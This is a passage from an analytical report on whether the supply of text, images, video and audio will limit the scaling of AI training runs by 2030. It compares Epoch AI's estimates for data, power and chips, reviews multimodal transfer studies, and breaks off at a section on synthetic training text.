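A training run that uses a modest amount of computation can therefore still need a lot of data. At Inkling's ratio, a run of 1e26 FLOP would need more tokens than the low estimate of the effective stock. Anthropic has not disclosed its ratio. Nesov guesses that the models in the Claude Opus 4 series had about 450 billion active parameters. At 60 tokens per parameter, that would mean about 27 trillion tokens and 7e25 FLOP. These figures are consistent with Kaplan's statement, though Nesov chose them partly to fit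 it.

Nesov also points out that "most" allows for exceptions. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 1e26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He expects the company's next large pretraining run, which it has delayed until January 2027, to use about 1.5e27 FLOP. That run would need about 70 trillion tokens at 20 per parameter, or 120 trillion at 60. If he is right, the largest runs will reach the low end of the effective stock in 2027, even though most models people use need far less data.

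### Whether pretraining data has peaked

In 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data could halt the scaling of AI, according to Villalobos and colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known claim that AI has already reached a data limit. "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more," he told the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024, adding that there is only one internet. He predicted that pretraining "as we know it" would end as a result.

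By contrast, Raschka (2026), an AI researcher and author, wrote in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* on 22 November that "pre-training is not plateauing, but it's boring". Raschka expects large companies to keep investing in it, with some of the gains coming from unglamorous decisions such as how much code to include in the data.

Sutskever's and Raschka's claims are compatible. Sutskever's is about the supply of text, which could stop growing while pretraining continued to improve through better filtering, better model design or more computation. Raschka's is about results, and the evidence for it came from OpenAI on the same day. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's own code, which was kept out of training.

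In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed these figures with a colleague at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the loss, with a break in February 2026. Before the break, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, which lowers perplexity by about 2% a year. Afterward it fell about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year, which lowers perplexity by about 14% a year.

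Until early 2026, OpenAI's perplexity scores seemed to have plateaued. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Someone looking at OpenAI's results in 2024 or 2025 could reasonably have concluded that pretraining had reached a limit.

The later improvement makes it unlikely that this limit was a lack of text, because the web did not suddenly grow in 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests, without claiming to know, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits the public timeline. For example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years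 of research.

The measurements have weaknesses. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small, as OpenAI admits, and that the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The test set is also all code, so a developer could lower the loss by training on more code without improving much on other text. Because OpenAI did not say how much data each model used, no one can tell from the curve whether the company is close to using up the supply.

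Data quality may have mattered more than quantity. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models on public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, pairing them with training methods from each of those years. They used up to 1e19 FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Newer datasets reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and newer models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

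At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 1e19 FLOP uses only about 6 billion tokens, so none of these models was short of text. The gain must have come from what the datasets contained. Selection may not help as much in the largest runs, because they need so much text that developers cannot be as strict about what they leave out.

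## How much images, audio and video add

Developers who run short of text could also train on images, audio and video. How far this would relieve the shortage depends on how much of each exists, how many text tokens an image or a second of video is worth, and whether training on these media teaches a model anything beyond how to handle them. The value in tokens is especially uncertain: the top of the range is 145 times the bottom. In recent experiments, training on images and video has done little to improve models' predictions of ordinary text.

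### How much there is

In its 2024 study of the limits on training runs in 2030, Epoch AI estimated that the internet has about 10 trillion seconds of video, perhaps 10 trillion images, and 0.5 to 1 trillion seconds of public audio, not counting the sound in videos.

The video estimate has the best support. It uses academic research that estimated there were about 14 billion YouTube videos averaging 615 seconds, or 8.6 trillion seconds in total. The upload rate implies a similar total. According to Villalobos and colleagues, people upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, which is about 0.95 trillion seconds a year, or 9.5 trillion over ten years. The median video lasts only about a minute, as Educating Silicon notes, so the shorter half of the videos makes up at most 5% of the total length.

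The figure for images is less reliable. Epoch AI starts with an estimate that people take roughly 1 trillion photos a year, and assumes about ten years' worth. But many photos never leave the owner's phone or private storage, so developers may be able to download far fewer.

For audio, Epoch AI starts with the 143 million episodes in the Podcast Index, a public directory. At about 40 minutes each, they total about 350 billion seconds. Spotify's 100 million songs add only 24 billion seconds. The estimate leaves out the soundtracks of videos, which largely repeat what the videos contain.

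### How an image becomes tokens

A language model processes a sequence of tokens, so software first has to turn an image into tokens, often by cutting it into square patches. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) resized each image to 224 by 224 pixels and used patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 tokens. Each patch is 588 numbers, the red, green and blue values of its 196 pixels. The model converts these into a list of numbers as long as the one it uses for a text token, so it can process patches and words together.

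The number of tokens is a design choice. Patches half as wide would turn the same picture into 1,024 tokens, and patches twice as wide would turn it into 64. Smaller patches preserve more detail, such as fine print, but take more computation.

Other systems use an encoder, a separate program that represents the image with codes from a fixed list, much as a tokenizer represents text with tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Chameleon model uses 1,024 codes for an image of 512 by 512 pixels. A more compact encoder from 2024 uses 32 codes for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. Chameleon uses eight times as many codes per pixel.

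### What an image is worth in text

Epoch AI used such encoders to estimate how much text an image is equivalent to. A code from a longer list can carry more information. The compact encoder has a list of 2,048 codes, so each carries up to 11 bits, while a token from a typical text vocabulary of about 65,000 carries up to 16. An image is then worth

32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens

This is Epoch AI's central value. The top of its range comes from an older encoder that uses 256 codes of 18 bits each, or about 290 text tokens. The bottom is 2 tokens, from a 2020 study which estimated that an image conveys as much information beyond its caption as two or three words. But the images in that study measured 32 by 32 pixels, 1/64 as many as the images behind the central value. Epoch AI calls the whole range "an extremely rough guess".

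These values measure how compactly software can store an image, which may have little to do with how much a model learns from it. Much of the information in a photo describes details such as the texture of a lawn.

Epoch AI applied the same range to each second of video, though its own evidence suggests a lower value. People say only a few words per second, and video compresses well because neighboring frames are nearly identical. An hour of video takes up about 1 gigabyte, or 0.28 megabytes per second, while a high-resolution photo takes up about 2 megabytes. Judged by file size, a second of video contains about a seventh as much information as a photo, which would make it worth about 3 text tokens. All 10 trillion seconds would then be worth about 30 trillion tokens instead of 220 trillion.

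There are 20 trillion images and seconds of video combined, and the number of tokens assigned to each matters more than any plausible error in that count. The table adds the resulting visual tokens to the 510 trillion raw tokens of text on the indexed web, on the assumption that visual tokens are as useful as text.

| Text tokens per image or second | Images and video, in trillions of tokens | Total data compared with text alone | Computation it supports compared with text alone |
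|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 22 | 440 | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |
| 290 | 5,800 | 12 times | 150 times |

Epoch AI suggested that other media could plausibly triple the available data and allow training runs ten times larger, but its central value supports a smaller increase. With these counts, tripling the data would take about 50 tokens per item, and the tenfold increase in data that Epoch AI considered possible in 2025 would take about 230.

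For audio, Epoch AI starts with encoders that store a second of sound in under 1,500 bits, equivalent to at most 94 text tokens. At that rate, audio would total 50 to 100 trillion tokens. A second of a podcast would also count as four times as many tokens as a second of video, even though video usually has both pictures and sound. Speech contains only about 3 tokens of words per second, so nearly all of the 94 must encode the voice, the tone and the background noise. If only the words count, public audio adds no more than about 3 trillion tokens.

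### A different estimate from two months earlier

In June 2024, two months before Epoch AI's study, some of the same researchers published quite different totals. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that images were equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and video to 1,350 trillion. They counted each image or second of video as about 30 tokens, midway on a logarithmic scale between 3 and the hundreds that image encoders often use.

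That is close to 22, so the value per item explains little of the sixfold difference for video. Most of the difference comes from how the researchers treated websites other than YouTube. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that YouTube, with 7% of internet traffic, also has 7% of the video, so they multiplied YouTube's total by 14. Epoch AI cited the same 7% as a reason to think that the rest of the internet does not have much more video. The percentage is poor evidence for either conclusion, because traffic depends on how often people watch a video as well as on how much video exists.

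The June paper also seems to contain an arithmetic error. Ten years of YouTube video, at a trillion seconds a year and 30 tokens a second, comes to 300 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. With the corrected figure, its method would give about 4,300 trillion tokens for all video.

Villalobos and colleagues counted more visual data than Epoch AI but were less optimistic about it. They concluded that images and video could not prevent a shortage, while Epoch AI thought they would help moderately. The two views differ less than they seem to. Adding 1,650 trillion tokens to the 510 trillion of text multiplies the stock by 4.2. That would support 18 times as much computation, but it would delay the shortage by less than two years if datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year.

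Video is much easier to produce than text. Manufacturers made about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would produce about 20,000 times the 10 trillion seconds of video now online. Most of that footage would be extremely repetitive. Scientific data is also plentiful but repetitive. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that astronomy and genomics produce data equivalent to about 1e18 tokens, roughly 2,000 times the text on the indexed web. But at most 0.4% of the human genome varies from person to person, and Epoch AI thinks biological databases would shrink to tens of trillions of tokens without the repetition.

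### Whether images and video improve text

Developers already train on images so that their models can understand and generate them. Among the models Epoch AI looked at in 2024, images made up 15 to 37% of the training data. Epoch AI expects companies to train on more audio and video to build products such as voice assistants, live translation and programs that operate a web browser. But a model that gets better at describing photos does not necessarily get better at law or programming. To relieve a shortage of text, visual data would have to improve those skills too.

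*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to measure such transfer. The researchers trained models on seven pairs of media, such as speech and text or images and code, and fitted a formula in which two media help each other but also compete for the model's capacity. The two effects balance at what they called the "competition barrier", where a model trained on both media does as well as the average of two models trained on one each. The formula predicts how large a model and dataset must be to pass the barrier, and the team tested the prediction on speech and text with models of 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters. Epoch AI cites the work as evidence that speech and text can improve each other, perhaps more so at larger scale.

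The test is not strict enough to answer the question about text, because it averages the two media. A model could pass the barrier by getting much better at speech and slightly worse at text. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies another weakness in the formula, which treats the benefit as a constant and so implies that the benefit will outweigh competition at some scale. Several later studies added plain text to their image data, which makes it hard to separate the effect of matching images with text from the effect of having more data.

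Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, on a mixture of captioned images, web pages containing images, and plain text. These models scaled in nearly the same way as models trained on text alone. With ten times the computation, the best model was 3.4 times as large and trained on 3.0 times as many tokens. This suggests that a developer can plan a training run on mixed data much like one on text, but it doesn't show whether training on images makes a model better at text.

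Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of web text, and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. The model trained with raw video predicted new web text slightly better than the text-only model. Adding captioned images gave the worst result, and adding a mixture of video, captioned images and robot navigation data was slightly worse than using text alone. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every model trained with additional data did slightly worse than the text-only model.

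Tong and colleagues blame most of the harm on the captions, which use language differently from ordinary web text. The more a set of captions differed, the more it worsened the model's predictions. They conclude that video is compatible with text and may even help.

A forecast of the data supply that counts visual tokens as text assumes that they are as useful as text, which is a much stronger claim than that the two are compatible. If a token of video had been as useful as a token of text, the model trained with video would have matched one trained on 1.04 trillion tokens of text. Its perplexity would then have been about 2.4% lower than the text-only model's, by the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted. Tong and colleagues instead describe the model trained with video as matching the text-only model. In a separate comparison at 1e21 FLOP, the model trained on both text and images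 had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for the model trained on text alone. When the models were mixtures of experts, the text-only model had the lower perplexity, at 12.0 against 12.3.

### When media compete

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from Meta and Oxford, looks at what makes images help or harm. The researchers trained models on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of images, mostly without captions, and compared them with a model trained on the text alone. They varied the kind of image from plain backgrounds to natural photos:

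| Added images | Change in perplexity on text (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain colored backgrounds | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photos | +0.075 |

Training on photos and video, which contain the most information about the world, made the model slightly worse at text, while training on images with almost no information made it better. A plain blue square cannot teach a model facts, so the improvement must come from some effect on the training process. According to the researchers, two media always help each other to some extent, but complex images also take up capacity the model needs for text.

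These effects are small. By the same refitted formula, adding photos did about as much harm as removing 4% of the text, assuming the text-only model had a perplexity of about 19, like similar models in the study. The team used a single random seed throughout, so the results do not show how much such small differences would vary by chance. Chance may explain why this study found slight harm from video while Tong and colleagues found a slight benefit, though the two teams also used different kinds of video.

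The model's design mattered more than the choice of images. When text and images shared all of the model's parameters, adding even plain backgrounds raised perplexity by 0.272. When each medium had its own feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, perplexity fell by 0.211. Developers can therefore reduce some of the competition between text and images by changing the model's design.

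Text improves a model's handling of images much more than images improve its handling of text. With the number of image tokens fixed at 50 billion, adding up to 200 billion tokens of text steadily improved how well the models understood and generated images. When the researchers raised the share of text from 10% to 90% in longer runs of 1 trillion tokens, perplexity on text fell from 19.3 to 15.5, while scores on questions about images peaked at about 70% text. The pattern held in models with 13.5 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. Raising the share of text from 50% to 70%, at the expense of image generation, improved the average score on language tests from 52.9% to 54.3% and on image questions from 41.4% to 43.1%. A developer who replaced scarce text with images could therefore end up with a model that is worse at both language and image questions.

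Saving the images until the text runs out also seems worse than using them from the start. In another test at the same scale, the researchers held back all visual data until 60% of the way through training, then added the same total amount. The resulting model scored about one point lower on both language and images than one trained with them from the start. The researchers caution that most of their work used still images, and that models with more than a trillion parameters might have room for complex images without competition between images and text.

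Models may also need much of the visual data just to learn vision. Tong and colleagues found that the best dataset size grows with computation, C, as C^0.53 for text and C^0.63 for images. They calculated that the ratio of visual data to text a model needs would be 51 times greater at 1 trillion parameters than at 1 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, the two exponents are closer, and the ratio would be about 10 times greater. Both figures are long extrapolations, since the largest runs used 1e21 FLOP, about 1/20,000 of GPT-4's computation. Shukor and colleagues found no such imbalance, but their models produced only text, while Tong and colleagues' models also had to generate images.

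### Learning about the physical world

Video more clearly helps with tasks that involve seeing and moving. Tong and colleagues gave a model four frames from a robot's camera and a movement, such as a left turn, and trained it to predict what the camera would show next. They then tested whether the model could use its predictions to plan a route. Training on 50 billion tokens each of navigation data and ordinary video gave more accurate routes than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Adding captioned images or text instead of video also helped, but less.

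Very little robot navigation data was necessary. When the researchers fixed the total training data at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data, the results were already competitive at 1% and hardly improved above that. They found a similar pattern for questions about images. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of these questions and 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or text did better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of questions alone.

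So for these skills, ordinary video can replace specialized data that is expensive to collect. But both comparisons tested visual tasks, so they do not show that training on more video improves a model's written reasoning about physical objects.

### Speech as a source of text

Recorded speech avoids the problem of transfer because speech-recognition software can turn it into text. Educating Silicon estimates how much text this would produce. For YouTube, the blogger starts with 14.7 billion public videos. About 54% have some speech in the first minute, but only 18% show a person talking to the camera, so the blogger assumes that a quarter would provide useful text. At an average of 615 seconds and 140 words per minute, these videos would contain 5.2 trillion words, or about 7 trillion tokens.

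| Source | Transcribed speech, in trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| YouTube | 7 |
| TikTok | 4.9 |
| Podcasts | 0.75 |
| Radio archives | 0.6 |
| Television archives | 0.07 |

Transcribing speech from sources such as TikTok and radio would yield about 13 trillion tokens, a little less than Llama 3's training set. Before any filtering, the transcripts would add between 7% and 26% to the 50 to 200 trillion usable tokens on the indexed web. The TikTok estimate assumes that there are 250 billion videos and that 18% of them contain speech, a share taken from YouTube. The radio estimate depends mostly on a guess about how many recordings survive.

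Epoch AI also suggests transcription as a way to get more text, but its example understates the amount. Epoch calculates that 30 million podcasts, at 10 minutes each and 3 tokens per second, would yield 2.7 billion tokens. The correct product is 54 billion, which is still tiny compared with the web.

Villalobos and colleagues raise the possibility that nearly all the useful information in videos is in the spoken words. If so, YouTube would provide about 7 trillion tokens, not the roughly 190 trillion that Epoch AI's central value implies. The two figures also overlap, so an estimate that uses the larger figure should not add the transcripts.

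The supply of speech is growing faster than the supply of written text. TikTok users post about 70 billion videos a year, which on the blogger's assumptions contain 1.4 trillion tokens of speech, and new YouTube videos add about 0.7 trillion. Together they add roughly 18% a year to the transcripts available from the two sites, compared with the 0 to 10% annual growth that Villalobos and colleagues assumed for web text.

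## Why the data estimate is wider than those for power and chips

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030. The top of the range is 50 to 100 times the bottom for power and chips, and more than 3,000 times the bottom for data. Most of the difference comes from converting tokens to computation, which squares any error in the estimate of the data supply. The supply is also harder to measure than power or chips, and there is no public record to check a forecast against.

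### The four constraints

The table gives Epoch AI's 80% intervals. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip in wide use at the time.

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Top divided by bottom | Largest run, in FLOP | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 23 | 2e28 to 2e30 | 100 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 20 | 1e29 to 5e30 | 50 |
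| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 50 | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3,300 |
| Latency | | | 3e30 to 1e32 | 33 |

Latency limits the speed of a training run. A model's layers have to work one after another, and a run can usefully process only a limited amount of text at once, so a large enough run could not finish in nine months, however many chips it had.

The ranges come from a simulation. For each input, such as the growth of chip production, the researchers guessed a middle value, a low value with a 10% chance that the truth is below it, and a high value with a 10% chance that the truth is above it. They fitted a smooth probability distribution to the three guesses. A program then repeatedly drew a random value for every input and calculated the largest training run possible under each constraint.

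When sampling the stocks of text, images and video, the researchers assumed a correlation of 0.7 between them, reasoning that if one is large, the others probably are too. This widens the data range because errors in the same direction are less likely to cancel. The assumption is questionable, since much of the uncertainty is measurement error. The text estimate relies on Google's result counts and the video estimate on a study of YouTube, so an error in one gives little reason to expect a similar error in the other.

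Two of the correlations for power and chips seem to have the wrong sign. The study uses a correlation of +0.5 between training length and growth in power, and the same between training length and growth in chip production. But the reason it gives is that developers short of power or chips would train for longer, which implies a negative correlation. If the simulation used the published signs, its ranges for power and chips are too wide, and the difference in width between them and the data range should be larger than the published results show.

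### Squaring the supply

Twice as many chips can do twice as much computation in the same time, but twice as much data supports four times as much computation. The 50-fold range in tokens therefore becomes a 2,500-fold range in FLOP. The published range is slightly wider because of rounding. With the study's more precise figures of 450 and 23,000 trillion tokens, C = 0.3 D² gives 6.1e28 and 1.6e32 FLOP.

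Without the squaring, the data range would be about as wide as the chip range in FLOP and narrower than the power range. Measured in its own units, the data supply is still more uncertain than the other two, but only by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

### If the ratio of 20 is wrong

The simulation fixes the number of tokens per parameter at exactly 20. For any other ratio, r, the formula is

C = 6D²/r

The ratio of training data to parameters varies widely among real models. In a table that Epoch AI compiled, it runs from about 2 for BLOOM, a 2022 model, to more than 550 for a version of Qwen2.5 from 2024. The three models trained with the most computation had ratios of 26, 39 and 235. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in downloadable models has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022.

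A higher ratio uses up the same data in a smaller run:

| Tokens per parameter | Largest run that the data would allow, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| 100 | 1e28 to 3e31 |
| 1,100 (the ratio for Inkling) | 1e27 to 3e30 |

This moves the whole range down without changing its width. Uncertainty about the ratio would widen the range, but not by much. If the ratio were uncertain by a factor of 10, independently of the supply, the range would widen from a factor of 2,600 (using the more precise token figures) to about 3,600.

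If a developer chooses the model's size for other reasons, such as the cost of running it, computation grows in proportion to the data rather than to its square. For a model with 1 trillion active parameters, the range would be 2.7e27 to 1.4e29 FLOP, a factor of about 50.

A developer can also go past the data limit by undertraining. By Epoch AI's calculation from the Chinchilla formula, undertraining by a factor of up to 3,000 might reduce the benefit of further computation only tenfold. So the top and bottom of the data range mark where returns start to fall faster, and training can continue past them. Power is a stricter limit because chips can't run without electricity.

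### Which inputs cause the uncertainty

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from a baseline of 510 trillion tokens of text and 440 trillion tokens' worth of images and video. The first three ranges are from Villalobos and colleagues, and the last is from Epoch AI.

| Input | Range | Factor in the input | Factor in total tokens | Factor in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
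| Pages in Google's index | 100 to 1,200 billion | 12 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Share left after filtering | 10 to 40% | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Gain from repetition | 3 to 5 times | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Text tokens per image or second of video | 2 to 290 | 145 | 11 | 130 |

The page count matters less here than in the estimate for text alone, because text is only about half of the total. The number of tokens assigned to each image or second of video matters most. If the errors are independent, it accounts for nearly 60% of the variance on a logarithmic scale, while the page count and filtering account for about 20% each. Using 2 tokens instead of 22 lowers the total by about 40%, but using 290 raises it more than sixfold.

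Together, these four inputs make the high estimate of available tokens about 25 times the low one. Learning the exact size of Google's index would reduce this factor to about 17. Learning how much text an image is worth would reduce it to about 8, if the answer were near 22 tokens. The published factor is 50, probably because the simulation also varied the number of images and videos and tied their stocks to the stock of text.

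### The high-end case

Epoch AI gives an example of how the supply could reach the top of the range:

1. The indexed web has 2,000 trillion tokens of text, close to the top of its interval.
2. There are 40 trillion images and seconds of video, worth 100 tokens each. They add 4,000 trillion, for a total of 6,000 trillion.
3. The stock doubles by 2030, to 12,000 trillion.
4. Filtering removes 80%, leaving 2,400 trillion.
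5. Developers train on this for ten passes, which makes 24,000 trillion.

The study rounds the result to about 20,000 trillion. At 24,000 trillion, the largest run would be 1.7e32 FLOP.

With the study's middle values, the same steps give about 6e29 FLOP. The 950 trillion tokens of text, images and video grow by half to about 1,400 trillion. Filtering removes four fifths of them, and training on the rest five times brings the total back to about 1,400 trillion. The high-end case has 17 times as much data and supports about 280 times as much computation.

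Some of the example's steps are hard to defend. Doubling the stock in six years would take growth of 12% a year, faster than the 0 to 10% that Villalobos and colleagues assumed for text. The example also counts ten passes as ten times as much fresh text, while the 2023 repetition formula gives a gain of 7.8 times. With the roughly threefold gain that Chai and Xiong measured for five passes, the total would be 7,200 trillion tokens, and the largest run would be 1.6e31 FLOP, less than a tenth of the example's figure.

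The bottom of the range may be too high as well. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens. If that stock grew 50% by 2030, it would reach 450 trillion, the bottom of the range for all data. The range therefore gives little weight to the possibility that images and video add almost nothing to what a model learns from text.

### What outsiders can measure

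Electricity companies meter the power they sell and sign contracts for it years ahead. In 2024 Dominion, the largest utility in Northern Virginia, had contracts with data centers for 5.8 gigawatts. New transmission lines take about ten years to complete, and the average wait to connect a new power source to the US grid had reached five years, so planners already know about many of the projects that could supply power in 2030.

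Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and they announce their plans. TSMC, the main manufacturer of Nvidia's chips, said it would expand its advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, by 60% a year through 2026. Manufacturers of the fast memory that AI chips need had sold nearly all their output until 2026. Epoch AI identified packaging and memory as the main limits on chip production, and its *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that both had been the bottlenecks in 2025.

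Outsiders can also see much of what developers build. Epoch AI tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, and estimates chip sales and ownership. It estimates that the largest known AI data center, the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips, and a cost of about $35 billion. It also estimates that five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It lists no comparable database of the text, audio and video that each company holds.

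Data also lacks a common unit of value. A kilowatt-hour is the same in any data center, and different chips can be converted to H100 equivalents and added up. A token's value depends on the text it comes from, the model's size and how often the model has already trained on that text. Prices are little help in measuring this value, because web pages cost almost nothing to copy, while publishers were getting offers of about $80 per million tokens for books.

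A European Union law has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since August 2025, but the summaries reveal little about quantity. The European Commission's template (2025) only requires developers to pick one of three size categories for their text, with boundaries at 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, which describes a collection of the summaries filed so far, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark are both in the top category. Llama 3, with its 15 trillion tokens, would also have been in that category, as would a model trained on the entire indexed web.

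The categories are deliberately broad. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the template balances disclosure against the protection of trade secrets. Developers also don't know whether to measure scraped content by file size, tokens or something else, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* points out.

Developers are secretive about computation too. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and training data and training computation were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. But outsiders can estimate computation from physical evidence, such as chips and buildings, that a collection of text doesn't leave.

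Financial records make spending even easier to forecast. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* used company filings to measure capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and found that it had grown by 70% a year. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected spending of $155.1 billion for the first quarter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the measured figure as $156.1 billion, so the projection was 0.6% too low.

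This was an easy test, because the projection looked only one quarter ahead, and assuming no change from the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have missed by just 10%. A forecast for 2030 is much harder. But even the easy test can't be run on the data supply, because nobody publishes a quarterly figure for usable text.

### Power and chip forecasts also miss

Good records do not prevent large errors. Several forecasts and estimates from 2025 and 2026 changed quickly:

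- In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) reported a forecast of just over $600 billion in capital spending by the large cloud companies. By the end of April, Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, put it about a sixth higher. The two totals may not cover the same companies.
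- In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that the largest training run of 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts if growth continued on trend. In September 2025 Epoch AI put it at about 10.
- The computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Power shortages might also delay new computing capacity, as TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Quarterly Earnings Takeaways Q3 2025* (2025) warned. In 2022 the utility Georgia Power revised its forecast, saying it would need 17 times more electricity than it had predicted 18 months earlier, partly because of data centers.

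The 2025 and 2026 revisions are all within about a factor of two, and the chip forecast has held up well so far. The 2024 study assumed that AI chip production would grow by 30 to 100% a year and the performance of each chip by 44%, which implies that the total computing power of new chips would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that it had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

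The share of that supply that a single training run will get is harder to predict. The study assumed that one run would get 16 to 40% of the chips available for AI, with most of a company's chips going to training. Epoch AI has since estimated that demand for tokens from AI models is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing three- to fourfold. Companies may therefore move chips from training to serving customers. Epoch AI also thinks most AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers.

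The length of training is another decision that affects power and chips but not data. The study allowed for runs of two to nine months, a factor of 4.5. According to Epoch AI, training time has been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year and should reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that would make little economic sense, because better chips and methods would arrive before they finished.

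The power and chip ranges are also narrower because the researchers deliberately left out extreme cases. They assumed that power would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts expected, although they thought developers could get much more by paying for new plants three to five years ahead. They also left out of the chip range their calculation that TSMC could support a training run of up to 2e31 FLOP if it devoted all its most advanced production to AI chips. Including that figure would make the top of the chip range 200 times the bottom, still far below the factor of 3,300 for data.

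### How likely data is to be the limit

Data has the widest range, but Epoch AI expected power to limit training first, followed by chips. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the data range is about 3.5e30 FLOP, 17 times the middle of the power range. If each range is roughly a bell curve on that scale, power has about a one in two chance of preventing a training run of 2e29 FLOP, and data and chips each have about a one in five chance. The data range is wide mainly because its top is 100 times the top of the power range, while its bottom is three times the bottom of the power range.

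These odds depend on the ratio of tokens to parameters. At 100 tokens per parameter, the chance that data would prevent the run rises to about one in three. At Inkling's ratio, it is nearly two in three, which would make data a more likely limit than power. The study also noted that mixtures of experts might use up the data in runs a tenth as large, but left this out because too little was known about how they scale.

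The odds also depend on images and video. The indexed web's 500 trillion tokens of text would grow to about 750 trillion by 2030, enough to support a training run of 1.7e29 FLOP. That is slightly below the middle of the power range, so with text alone, data and power would be about equally likely to limit training.

Developers are also closer to the data limit than their use of computation suggests. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the bottom of the data range. But Inkling's 45 trillion training tokens are already a tenth of the 450 trillion at the bottom.

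The range covers only data recorded from people and the world. Epoch AI thought synthetic data might increase the supply substantially, but left it out because the evidence was mixed. Including it would make data less likely to be the limit and would probably widen the range further.

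## Rewriting and generating training text with models

A developer who is short of text can have a model rewrite existing documents or produce new ones for as long as they are willing to pay for the computation. Many experiments have found that mixing rewritten text with ordinary web text improves small models. It is harder to tell whether this makes up for a shortage of fresh text. The best evidence suggests that rewriting stretches a fixed stock of text about twice as far as repetition alone, and that most of the gain comes from the first few versions of each document.

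### How a model's output can teach anything new

A model computes its output from its parameters, the prompt and some random numbers. Everything it has learned about the world came from its training data, so it seems odd that its output could teach another model anything the same data would not. There are four possible explanations:

- The output may present known facts more clearly. A model may learn little from a badly written page that mentions a fact once, and more from a summary or a set of questions and answers.
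- The model that writes may have learned from more text than the one in training, and so pass on some of that knowledge.
- Developers can keep the good outputs and discard the rest, which works best when a program can check the answers.
- The model can use computation to work something out. It might turn a page of prices into an arithmetic problem with a step-by-step solution that no web page contains.

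If most of the benefit came from a stronger model's knowledge, rewriting would help smaller developers catch up but would do little for the largest training runs, because leading developers have no stronger model to learn from.

When a model rewrites a document, most of the facts in the new text come from the document, but when it generates text from a short prompt, such as a topic for a textbook chapter, they come from its parameters. Rewriting has become the more common way to make pretraining data because it keeps more of the web's variety and works with small, cheap models.

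### Adding rewrites to web text

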